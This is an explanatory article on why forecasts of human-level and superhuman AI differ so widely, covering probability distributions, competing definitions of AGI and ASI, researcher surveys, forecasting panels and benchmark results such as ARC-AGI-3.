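# Why the date of superhuman AI is so hard to predict, and why some researchers study what comes after it

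## What a forecast of human-level AI states

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means artificial intelligence about as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, means AI far above human ability in virtually all domains. Researchers, companies and governments want to know when such systems will arrive because the date determines how long they have to prepare. People in the field call a forecast of that date a timeline, and they call the level of ability being forecast the threshold. Estimates range from 2027 to the second half of this century, and some forecasters have changed theirs by years within a few months.

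A proper timeline for human-level AI is a probability distribution over years. The forecaster divides 100% among future years according to how likely AI seems to reach human level in each, and may reserve some for the chance that it never does. Most public debate uses single dates instead, which causes much of the apparent disagreement.

Researchers have made such predictions since the field began. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a person in typed conversation so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The statistician I. J. Good added the idea that still underlies forecasts of the earliest dates. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that designing machines is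 an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century, but that date has passed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, from 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

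### Where AI stands in late 2026

*AI #195*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, covers the newest leading models as of November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol from OpenAI, and Hydrogen and Neon from Google. The most striking recent results are in mathematics. *AI #196* reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Machine checking makes such a claim easier to trust than most announcements, but a newsletter is weak evidence for such an important result.

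Other abilities lag well behind. The same issue describes AI models as remarkably bad at writing, and a week later, in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways. He still does most of his work with the older Claude Opus 5.5. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which limits what they can get done at work. In his view, anyone who expects GPT-6 to take over white-collar work has therefore misunderstood what automating a job involves.

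The most direct evidence on AI research itself comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. They estimated that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers are still in control and use it largely as an assistant. METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying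 it was proprietary and could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### Reading a distribution

Daniel Kokotajlo is executive director of the AI Futures Project, a research group known for predicting early dates for human-level AI. In early 2026 he forecast when an AI system would be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The philosopher Toby Ord examines that forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

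Kokotajlo's probability curve rises steeply to a peak in 2028, then falls slowly over decades. The peak is the mode, the most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster puts the chance at 50%, here 2030. The 80% interval runs from the year by which the chance reaches 10% to the year by which it reaches 90%, and Kokotajlo's runs from 2027 to sometime after 2050. Ord also divided the forecast by American presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. Adding up the probabilities year by year gives the following picture.

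| By | Chance that such a system exists |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| 2028, the mode | 27% |
| 2030, the median | 50% |
| January 2033 | 63% |
| January 2037 | 76% |
| Some point after 2050 | 90% |

The second row shows that Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year but gave only a 27% chance that the system would exist by then. The event can't happen in the past, so the curve is cut off on the early side, but it has no limit on the late side. Dozens of later years, each unlikely on its own, together hold most of the probability.

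Someone who wanted one number from Kokotajlo in early 2026 would probably have reported his median, "4 years". Ord objects that almost everyone hears that as between three and five years, which here means 2029 to 2031. Those years fall within a presidential term to which Kokotajlo gave 35% in total, so he saw at least a 65% chance that human-level AI would arrive outside that window. The single number also leaves out the 10% chance he gave to its being a year away and the 10% chance he gave to its being more than 25 years away. Ord imagines a policy maker who hears the whole distribution and concludes that the forecaster has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this undersells what the distribution contains but is a much better summary than "4 years".

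The median of a forecast also moves later as time passes without the predicted system appearing. Suppose that by January 2029 no such system exists and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else. He then has to rule out the 28% of his probability that lay before that date and treat the remaining 72% as the whole. His new median is the point where half of that 72% has accumulated, which is where his original curve reaches 64% (28 plus 36), at about the start of 2033. This is about three years later than his original median. Real forecasters learn a great deal in three years, so their revisions combine this mechanical shift with the effect of new evidence, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell how much each contributed.

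Journalists have confused the mode of a forecast with its median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. That was their most likely year, or mode, at the time of publication, and their medians were somewhat later, as they added in a note that November. When the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, compared the old mode with the new medians. Because the median of such a forecast is later than its mode, this comparison exaggerates any move towards later dates. The project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, though it admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

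### Two dates thirteen years apart

By November 2026 Kokotajlo expected AI much sooner than he had at the start of the year, mainly because of METR's findings at Anthropic. That month he talked on a podcast with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who has long given later dates. According to Patel's (2026) summary of the podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

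The thirteen-year gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts looks smaller once they give odds on the same event. For an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. In their conversation, Erdil gives a slightly lower figure for a slightly longer window, 10 to 20% over the next three years. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on more than he had thought. Both accept that the difference in probability is not huge, and that either number is high enough that society needs a workable plan.

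The two dates, 2027 and 2040, are for different events. One system in one data centre would be enough for superintelligence, while full automation means that machines do the work people now do across the economy. Companies could own a machine that outperforms every expert years before they handed it all the work, particularly physical work. The gap between the dates therefore reflects both how differently the men see AI progress and how long each thinks the world would take to adopt the technology.

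Given alone, "2040" leaves out as much of a forecast as "4 years" did. Erdil expects full automation around 2040, but he also gives perhaps a one-in-five chance that AI will surpass all human experts within about two years.

Kokotajlo's 2027 date needs similar care. He says in the conversation that AI companies are slightly more likely than not to automate all of AI research in 2027, but that it might instead happen in 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress would probably accelerate a lot after that. His colleagues at the AI Futures Project give similar odds. Their November update, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. These odds are too close to even to say that the forecasters "expect" superintelligence in 2027. The update's forecast is also conditional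 on nobody substantially and deliberately slowing AI development.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how much AI can speed up AI research without more hardware. As Erdil describes the idea, computing power stays fixed, and so, roughly, does the amount of data not generated by AI. If better AI models could use those resources efficiently enough to fit ten years of progress into six months, superintelligence might follow soon after AI automates research. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to put much confidence in this. Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not, and expects such progress to fix current models' shortcomings, including their need for enormous amounts of data.

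In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Over three months, he came to expect AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Ord's forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Mother Jones reports that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most place the extreme dangers a few years away rather than a few months.

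Ord had noticed that older forecasts which disagreed in this way also overlapped. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each gave a probability distribution for the year in which AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Their medians were far apart, but the distributions had the same lopsided shape, some more stretched out than others, and covered many of the same years. Ord thought that simply averaging the three would be reasonable.

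### Why the range stays wide

Five sources of uncertainty keep forecasters from narrowing the range much further. One is the choice of threshold, since people predicting different events will give different years even when they agree about the technology. Another is expert judgment. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reviewed forecasts by company leaders, AI researchers and three groups of specialist forecasters, and found none of them especially reliable.

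Analysts who prefer measurement can extend past trends, but they have to choose which trend. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on work inside OpenAI and Google, that AI handles far shorter tasks there than the best-known benchmark charts suggest, and that the gap is growing. The date also depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which is where Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree. Finally, it depends on decisions nobody has made yet about how much companies will spend on chips and power, and whether governments or the companies themselves will hold development back.

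People who cannot wait until the date is known have responded in two ways. Some plan for every plausible date, so that their work is useful whether the threshold comes in two years or in thirty. Others study what follows the threshold, on the premise that they can work on some questions about that period now without knowing when it will begin.

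## Why the threshold itself is disputed

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on what counts as AGI, and people in the field define it very differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions that forecasters and companies use. Some are based on what a machine can do, others on what its work costs or how much it changes the world.

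### Thresholds of ability

The lowest threshold in common use is the ability of an ordinary person. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin, et al., 2026), uses AGI to mean a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project sets a higher threshold, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which outdoes the best human experts at virtually all tasks. In early 2026, Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would reach roughly that level.

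ASI also has more than one meaning. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines it as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues set a higher threshold, requiring ASI to outperform groups of experts. They suggest imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. ASI would have to outperform this group in perhaps a tenth of the time. AI that only equalled human experts in every field would fall between their definitions of AGI and ASI.

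Some forecasters care only about AI research, because progress there could bring everything else sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when the superhuman AI researcher, or SAR, will arrive. A company has a SAR, roughly, when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses a similar choice to define the automated coder, which only has to replace software engineers.

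A SAR might be useless at law or nursing. Human researchers might still be worth employing alongside it, because the definition compares AI alone with people alone. Genewein and colleagues considered a stricter test, under which an AI counts as ASI only when adding a large group of people makes practically no difference to its performance. They decided against it, partly because people can use AI to extend their own abilities, which could push that point much further away.

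### Thresholds of cost, deployment and effect

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, includes price in its definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that did a job perfectly but cost ten times a human worker's wage would not count. In the same survey, AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labour, the point at which, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people.

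Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who used it in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Ord's forecast uses two markers, the power to take over the world and a doubled rate of progress. His essay for Forethought adds a third, that AI has made half of all people permanently unemployable. He chose this kind of threshold because most plans need to produce results before such changes begin. But the three could happen years apart, and the first is an ability while the other two are effects.

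Sarma and colleagues divide the process into three stages. First, a system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then companies put it into widely used products, and finally it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power between countries. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades later. Software can spread much faster; ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

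These are recent forecasts for five of the thresholds:

| Threshold | What defines it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Ability in one field | Likely during 2027 (AI Futures Project, November 2026) |
| TED-AI | Ability in nearly all fields | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 (AI Futures Project, November 2026) |
| Transformative AI | Mainly effect | Median 2038 (Ord, 2026) |
| HLMI | Ability and cost, for tasks | Median 2047 (AI Impacts survey, 2023) |
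| Full automation of labour | Ability and cost, for occupations | Median 2116 (AI Impacts survey, 2023) |

Different people made these forecasts at different times, so differences in definition cannot explain the whole spread. The two AI Impacts dates make a better comparison because they come from one survey of AI researchers.

### What wording does to dates

The survey's median date for full automation of labour is 69 years later than its median date for HLMI, even though one should follow the other almost at once. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation better and more cheaply too.

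Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey's instructions for both thresholds were to consider feasibility, not adoption, so deployment can explain the gap only if many respondents ignored them. Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, could not account for the difference either. Perhaps "every task" sounds like an abstract milestone for software, while "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons and plumbers and ask which job would be automated last. Whatever the cause, neither date can be taken as a firm belief among AI researchers about the technology. Even with the definition held fixed, asking the question another way moves the survey's estimates by ten to fifteen years.

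The term HLMI has had two definitions. In an earlier survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The 2023 survey used it for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, which is a far higher bar. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text, at one point attach the older definition to the 2023 results. A reader would conclude that researchers expected typical human performance in 2047, when they were asked about something much harder.

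Forecasting platforms try to avoid vagueness by naming tests in advance. Metaculus, where anyone can submit a forecast, has two long-running questions about general AI, and both require a single system to pass four tests:

- For "weakly general AI", the system must pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver award, and score 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with pronouns that take common sense to interpret. It must also reach the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.
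- For the "first general AI system", the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners who can send images and audio, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions when given a suitable robot body. It must also average 90% on a question set covering dozens of academic subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

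In late July 2026, Metaculus' list of questions gave August 2028 for the weaker version and October 2032 for the stronger. The stronger version adds a robot and much tougher questioning, which forecasters apparently expect to take about four more years. Both dates predate METR's report on Anthropic.

Sarma and colleagues think that such criteria probably make Metaculus' dates earlier than survey dates, since narrow criteria are easier to meet than broad ones. Narrow criteria can also cause delay, because the question stays open if a system passes three of the tests and nobody runs the fourth. In July 2026, five months after four academics had argued in *Nature* that full AGI was already here, forecasters still placed "weakly general AI" two years in the future.

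### Whether current AI already counts

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines now exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They argue, in Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, that we judge whether a person is intelligent by gathering increasingly demanding evidence, rather than by one decisive test. The lowest tier of evidence is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they say general intelligence cannot require because few humans ever achieve it. On their account, leading language models had already reached the first two tiers.

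Many definitions of AGI do demand more of machines than of people. No human is an expert at virtually everything, yet we consider humans generally intelligent. But the argument is weak where it infers general ability from test results. We can assume that a person who wins an olympiad medal can also learn a new job over a few months, because these abilities occur together in people. They often don't in AI, and Patel's complaint is that current models lack basic abilities to learn.

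By September 2026 industry leaders were making the same claim. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

Much of the excitement was about Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember.

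In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that Astra can build on its earlier work. The two best scores came from different settings for how long the model reasons. At "high", Astra scored 54.8% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the other. At "low", it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. OpenAI reported a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

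The right score to use depends on what is being compared. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so it is the right one for comparing models. Many news reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects Astra's figure to 62.7%, its score in the standard harness, which is still a very large jump from 7.8%. The higher score is arguably better for comparing Astra with people, since human players don't forget their train of thought after every move. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness too.

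ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did well on efficiency, at least as measured in moves, needing fewer than the median human player on 96% of the levels in the more generous harness. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people learn to do. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

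On these games, Astra had the ability that HLMI requires but cost far too much to meet the definition. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed, so the same money would have paid for more than 1,000 games, far more than the benchmark contains.

### Uneven abilities on a continuous scale

Researchers call AI jagged when it is far above human level in some abilities and below it in others. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tests Claude Fable 5.2 in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He asked the model to turn a small light-up keyboard into a game console. With no public instructions, it figured out the device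 from existing software and produced six playable games on the first try. But he found that many kinds of work still had important parts that it did far worse than people. He calls the model "almost" AGI, or Jagged AGI.

Because AI's abilities are jagged, a small difference in how AGI is defined can change a forecast by years. Suppose that AI reaches human level in ten kinds of work, one every two years, beginning in 2020. A forecaster who defines AGI as human level in most of them would give 2030, when AI reaches human level in the sixth. Another who requires all ten would give 2038, eight years later, even though the two agree about every fact. Since today's models are already superhuman in many respects, Genewein and colleagues expect that the first system to match the median human on most tasks will far exceed people on many others.

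It would help if intelligence had a natural dividing line somewhere near the human level. The best-known mathematical definition gives no reason to expect one. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed scoring an agent by its average performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is a task and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected performance on it. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. The sum runs over all tasks and gives simpler ones more weight. A task that takes ten bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes twenty.

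The maximum score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could ever run, and every real system scores below it. The median human has a score too, but the mathematics gives that score no special status. Genewein and colleagues therefore see no need for sharp definitions of AGI and ASI, so long as the two are clearly far apart on the scale. They don't apply the formula literally, which would be impossible because there is no general method for calculating K. The formula also reduces a whole profile of abilities to one number, so it doesn't show whether a high score comes from balanced abilities or from a few extreme ones.

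The human level also depends on the tools people have. People with textbooks and computers can do more than people without them, and people with AI can do more still. In the extreme case, humans could match ASI at any task by building ASI and letting it do the work. This is why Genewein and colleagues limit their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010.

### Whether the disagreement is only about words

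Ord thinks the term AGI is useful even though its threshold is blurry, while some commentators conclude that such terms are useless. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers who see it from far below can sensibly plan for it by roping themselves together, because they won't see far inside it, and by bringing cameras for the view from above. As they climb, the haze thickens gradually, and they can't say at which step they entered the cloud. Later they all agree that they are above it, which corresponds to superintelligence. The concept of the cloud was most useful for planning on the ground and least useful at the blurry edge. Ord thinks AI has already reached the haze. He would set the bar for AGI somewhat higher than Chen and colleagues do, but he accepts that the matter is debatable.

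If he is right, "AGI" will become less and less useful for deciding when to act, and people will need narrower thresholds instead. RAND found in policy exercises in 2024 that participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Someone worried about dangerous abilities needs to know when a system with them first exists in a laboratory, while an education ministry can watch for the effect on jobs, which will probably come later.

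Better definitions would remove some of the disagreement about dates, but much would remain. Ord points to a chart of individual answers to the AI Impacts surveys, in which researchers given the same definition of HLMI gave very different dates. The combined forecasts have 80% intervals that stretch from years to centuries. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil also made forecasts far apart from each other in 2023, though all three used the same definition.

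The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is a narrower target, but forecasters disagree about when it will arrive too. The AI Futures Project's forecasters all think a SAR is likely in 2027, while Mowshowitz, using the same definition and having read the same evidence, puts the chance somewhat below 50%. Forecasters also change their minds while the definition stays the same. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds of a SAR before 2029, but by November, after METR's measurements had changed, he thought 2027 likely.

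Experts can disagree just as widely about an event that sounds definite. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that asked experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of the seven, so if the proof by Claude and Alpöge holds up, the event may have happened about a year after the survey. People could still argue about whether AI solved the problem, since a mathematician worked on the proof.

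## What surveys and forecasting panels measure

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times about when machines will outdo people at every task. The latest survey dates from December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, five years earlier than the date from the 2023 survey. People often quote such a date as what experts believe, but it also depends on whom the surveyors asked, how they worded the question and how they combined the replies.

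### Polls of AI researchers

At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked the audience how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published these votes in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), along with their own poll from 2012 and 2013, which received 170 replies from about 550 people invited across four groups. The median estimates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in its older and easier sense, were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

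The headline date would have been almost a decade later without the replies from people who had attended two conferences on AGI. This group, most of them committed to building AGI, supplied 72 of the replies, and their median date for even odds was 2040. The medians were between 2048 and 2050 for the other three groups, which were attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the field's 100 most-cited authors.

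AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences or, since 2023, in one journal, rather than picking experts by hand. The questions have stayed almost the same since 2016, so results from different years can be compared. The numbers of respondents below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article by the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

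| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

These medians moved earlier with each new survey, although the passing years alone should have pushed them later, so the researchers must have seen more progress than they expected. The largest change came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts also widened its pool from two publication venues to six in 2023, which may explain a little of the change.

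The newest of these answers were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. The trade publication Cybernews ran a more recent poll in October 2026, but it had only 103 respondents, all of whom had published or contributed to AI research. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% of them said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and another 19% within three to five. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is far easier to achieve than HLMI. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference from 2042 comes from researchers changing their minds. Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. About 52% said that reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of respondents must believe this while also thinking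 that AGI is here or at most five years away.

### How the question and the arithmetic affect the date

AI Impacts asks for dates in two ways and, according to its *FAQ* on methods, assigns respondents to one or the other at random. Some respondents see fixed years and give a probability for each, such as the chance of HLMI within 20 years. Others see fixed probabilities and give a year for each, such as the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance. Both methods describe the same curve, so the two groups should agree on average.

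Survey respondents give later dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) when asked for a probability than when asked for a year. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, respondents asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% gave a median answer of 40 years. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median answer of 30%. AI Impacts assigned the groups at random, so a real difference in opinion is unlikely to explain the gap. People may hesitate both to give a high percentage for something so uncertain and to name a year far beyond their own lifetimes. AI Impacts combines both kinds of answer, so the published date falls between two that can be more than a decade apart.

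*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes two steps for combining the answers. Each respondent gives only three points on a curve, so the analyst first fits a full probability distribution to each person's points, then combines the distributions into one. For HLMI in 2023, the researchers fitted gamma distributions, which are lopsided curves with a long tail of late dates, to 1,714 sets of answers, according to a passage of their paper that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*. Other curves or methods of combination would produce somewhat different dates.

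Averaging the distributions can change the forecast date. Suppose one respondent is certain that HLMI will exist by 2040, a second gives it a 40% chance by then, and a third gives it 10%. The average is 50%, so the combined forecast is 2040, even though two of the three think HLMI will probably arrive later. Müller and Bostrom instead took the year each person gave for even odds and reported the median, which in this example would be later than 2040.

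Researchers also give answers that are hard to reconcile about when AI will automate its own development. 80,000 Hours points out that in the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job was 5% by 2033 and 10% by 2043. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task, which would include AI research, by 2047. Part of the discrepancy may come from comparing a median answer with an average of distributions.

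### How much the respondents disagree

The combined date hides enormous disagreement. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081, with a standard deviation of 153 years. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers can raise the mean a lot but barely change the median. These figures exclude the seven people who said the chance would never reach 50%. Answers to the AI Impacts surveys were similarly scattered.

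Some of this disagreement corresponds to where respondents work. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found that academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Company staff may be responding to developments they see before everyone else, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join those companies, but interviews with 25 people can't establish which explanation is right.

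It also affects how to read the larger surveys, which probably underrepresent company researchers. AI Impacts finds its respondents through their publications, and the leading companies publish less than they used to. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier than others in 2023, but were 84% as likely to reply as the average person contacted. Both gaps suggest that researchers expect HLMI somewhat earlier than the surveys indicate.

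Only 15% of the people who received the survey in 2023 answered it, and 10% in 2024. When Grace (2024) posted *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* online, a reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts replies that its 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that people who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar outcome as everyone else. This is a good answer about the survey's risk figures, but it doesn't directly address the dates. Even a perfectly representative survey would only measure what researchers think, and AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts rough estimates.

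### Panels and forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tries to measure accuracy as well as opinion. Through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), it asks specific, numerical questions of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. It then compares their forecasts with what happens, according to a *Bloomberg* article on Insider.gr. In 71% of cases, the public expected less progress than the experts did.

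In April and May 2026, FRI asked the panel about AGI, meaning AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The experts' median probability of that was 80%, so someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%, and it would not reach 50% until some years later.

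These dates are surprisingly late, given that FRI's definition leaves out physical work, which HLMI includes, and that the panel had seen more than a year of further progress since AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042. The two groups evidently judge AI's prospects differently.

The experts on the panel also disagree widely. The most optimistic quarter expect drugs discovered by AI to make up at least half of US sales of newly approved drugs by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expect 10% or less, according to figures that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reproduces on his blog.

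He also repeats a figure that FRI had to correct. The institute originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. It had actually asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a rapid scenario best matched the state of AI, and the average answer was 23%. An expert might give that answer because they are sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", or because they see a 23% chance that the whole panel will. FRI reworded its report after readers pointed this out. Similarly, the 80% figure is the chance that most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which also depends on how they interpret the definition.

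Metaculus updates its combined forecasts continuously. In 2020, its median for the stricter of its two general AI questions was 50 years away. By early 2025, it was 2031. A year later it was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours, and by late July 2026 it was October 2032. The median has therefore moved later as well as earlier, although people often speak of timelines as if they only get shorter. The forecasters choose to take part, and 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in AI.

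### Why expertise helps so little

For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions differed considerably, but most commonly placed it 15 to 25 years away. Müller and Bostrom mention the same habit of expecting it in "25 years or so", regardless of when the prediction is made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that they could not tell experts' predictions from non-experts', but they later agreed with Katja Grace, who had traced this result to a spreadsheet error.

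In 2016, researchers put HLMI 45 years away. The AI Impacts medians of 2023 and 2024 were 24 and 18 years away. These later figures fall within Armstrong and Sotala's most common range, so they may reflect the field's old habit of predicting AI about that far away, but a constant habit would not explain the change since 2016.

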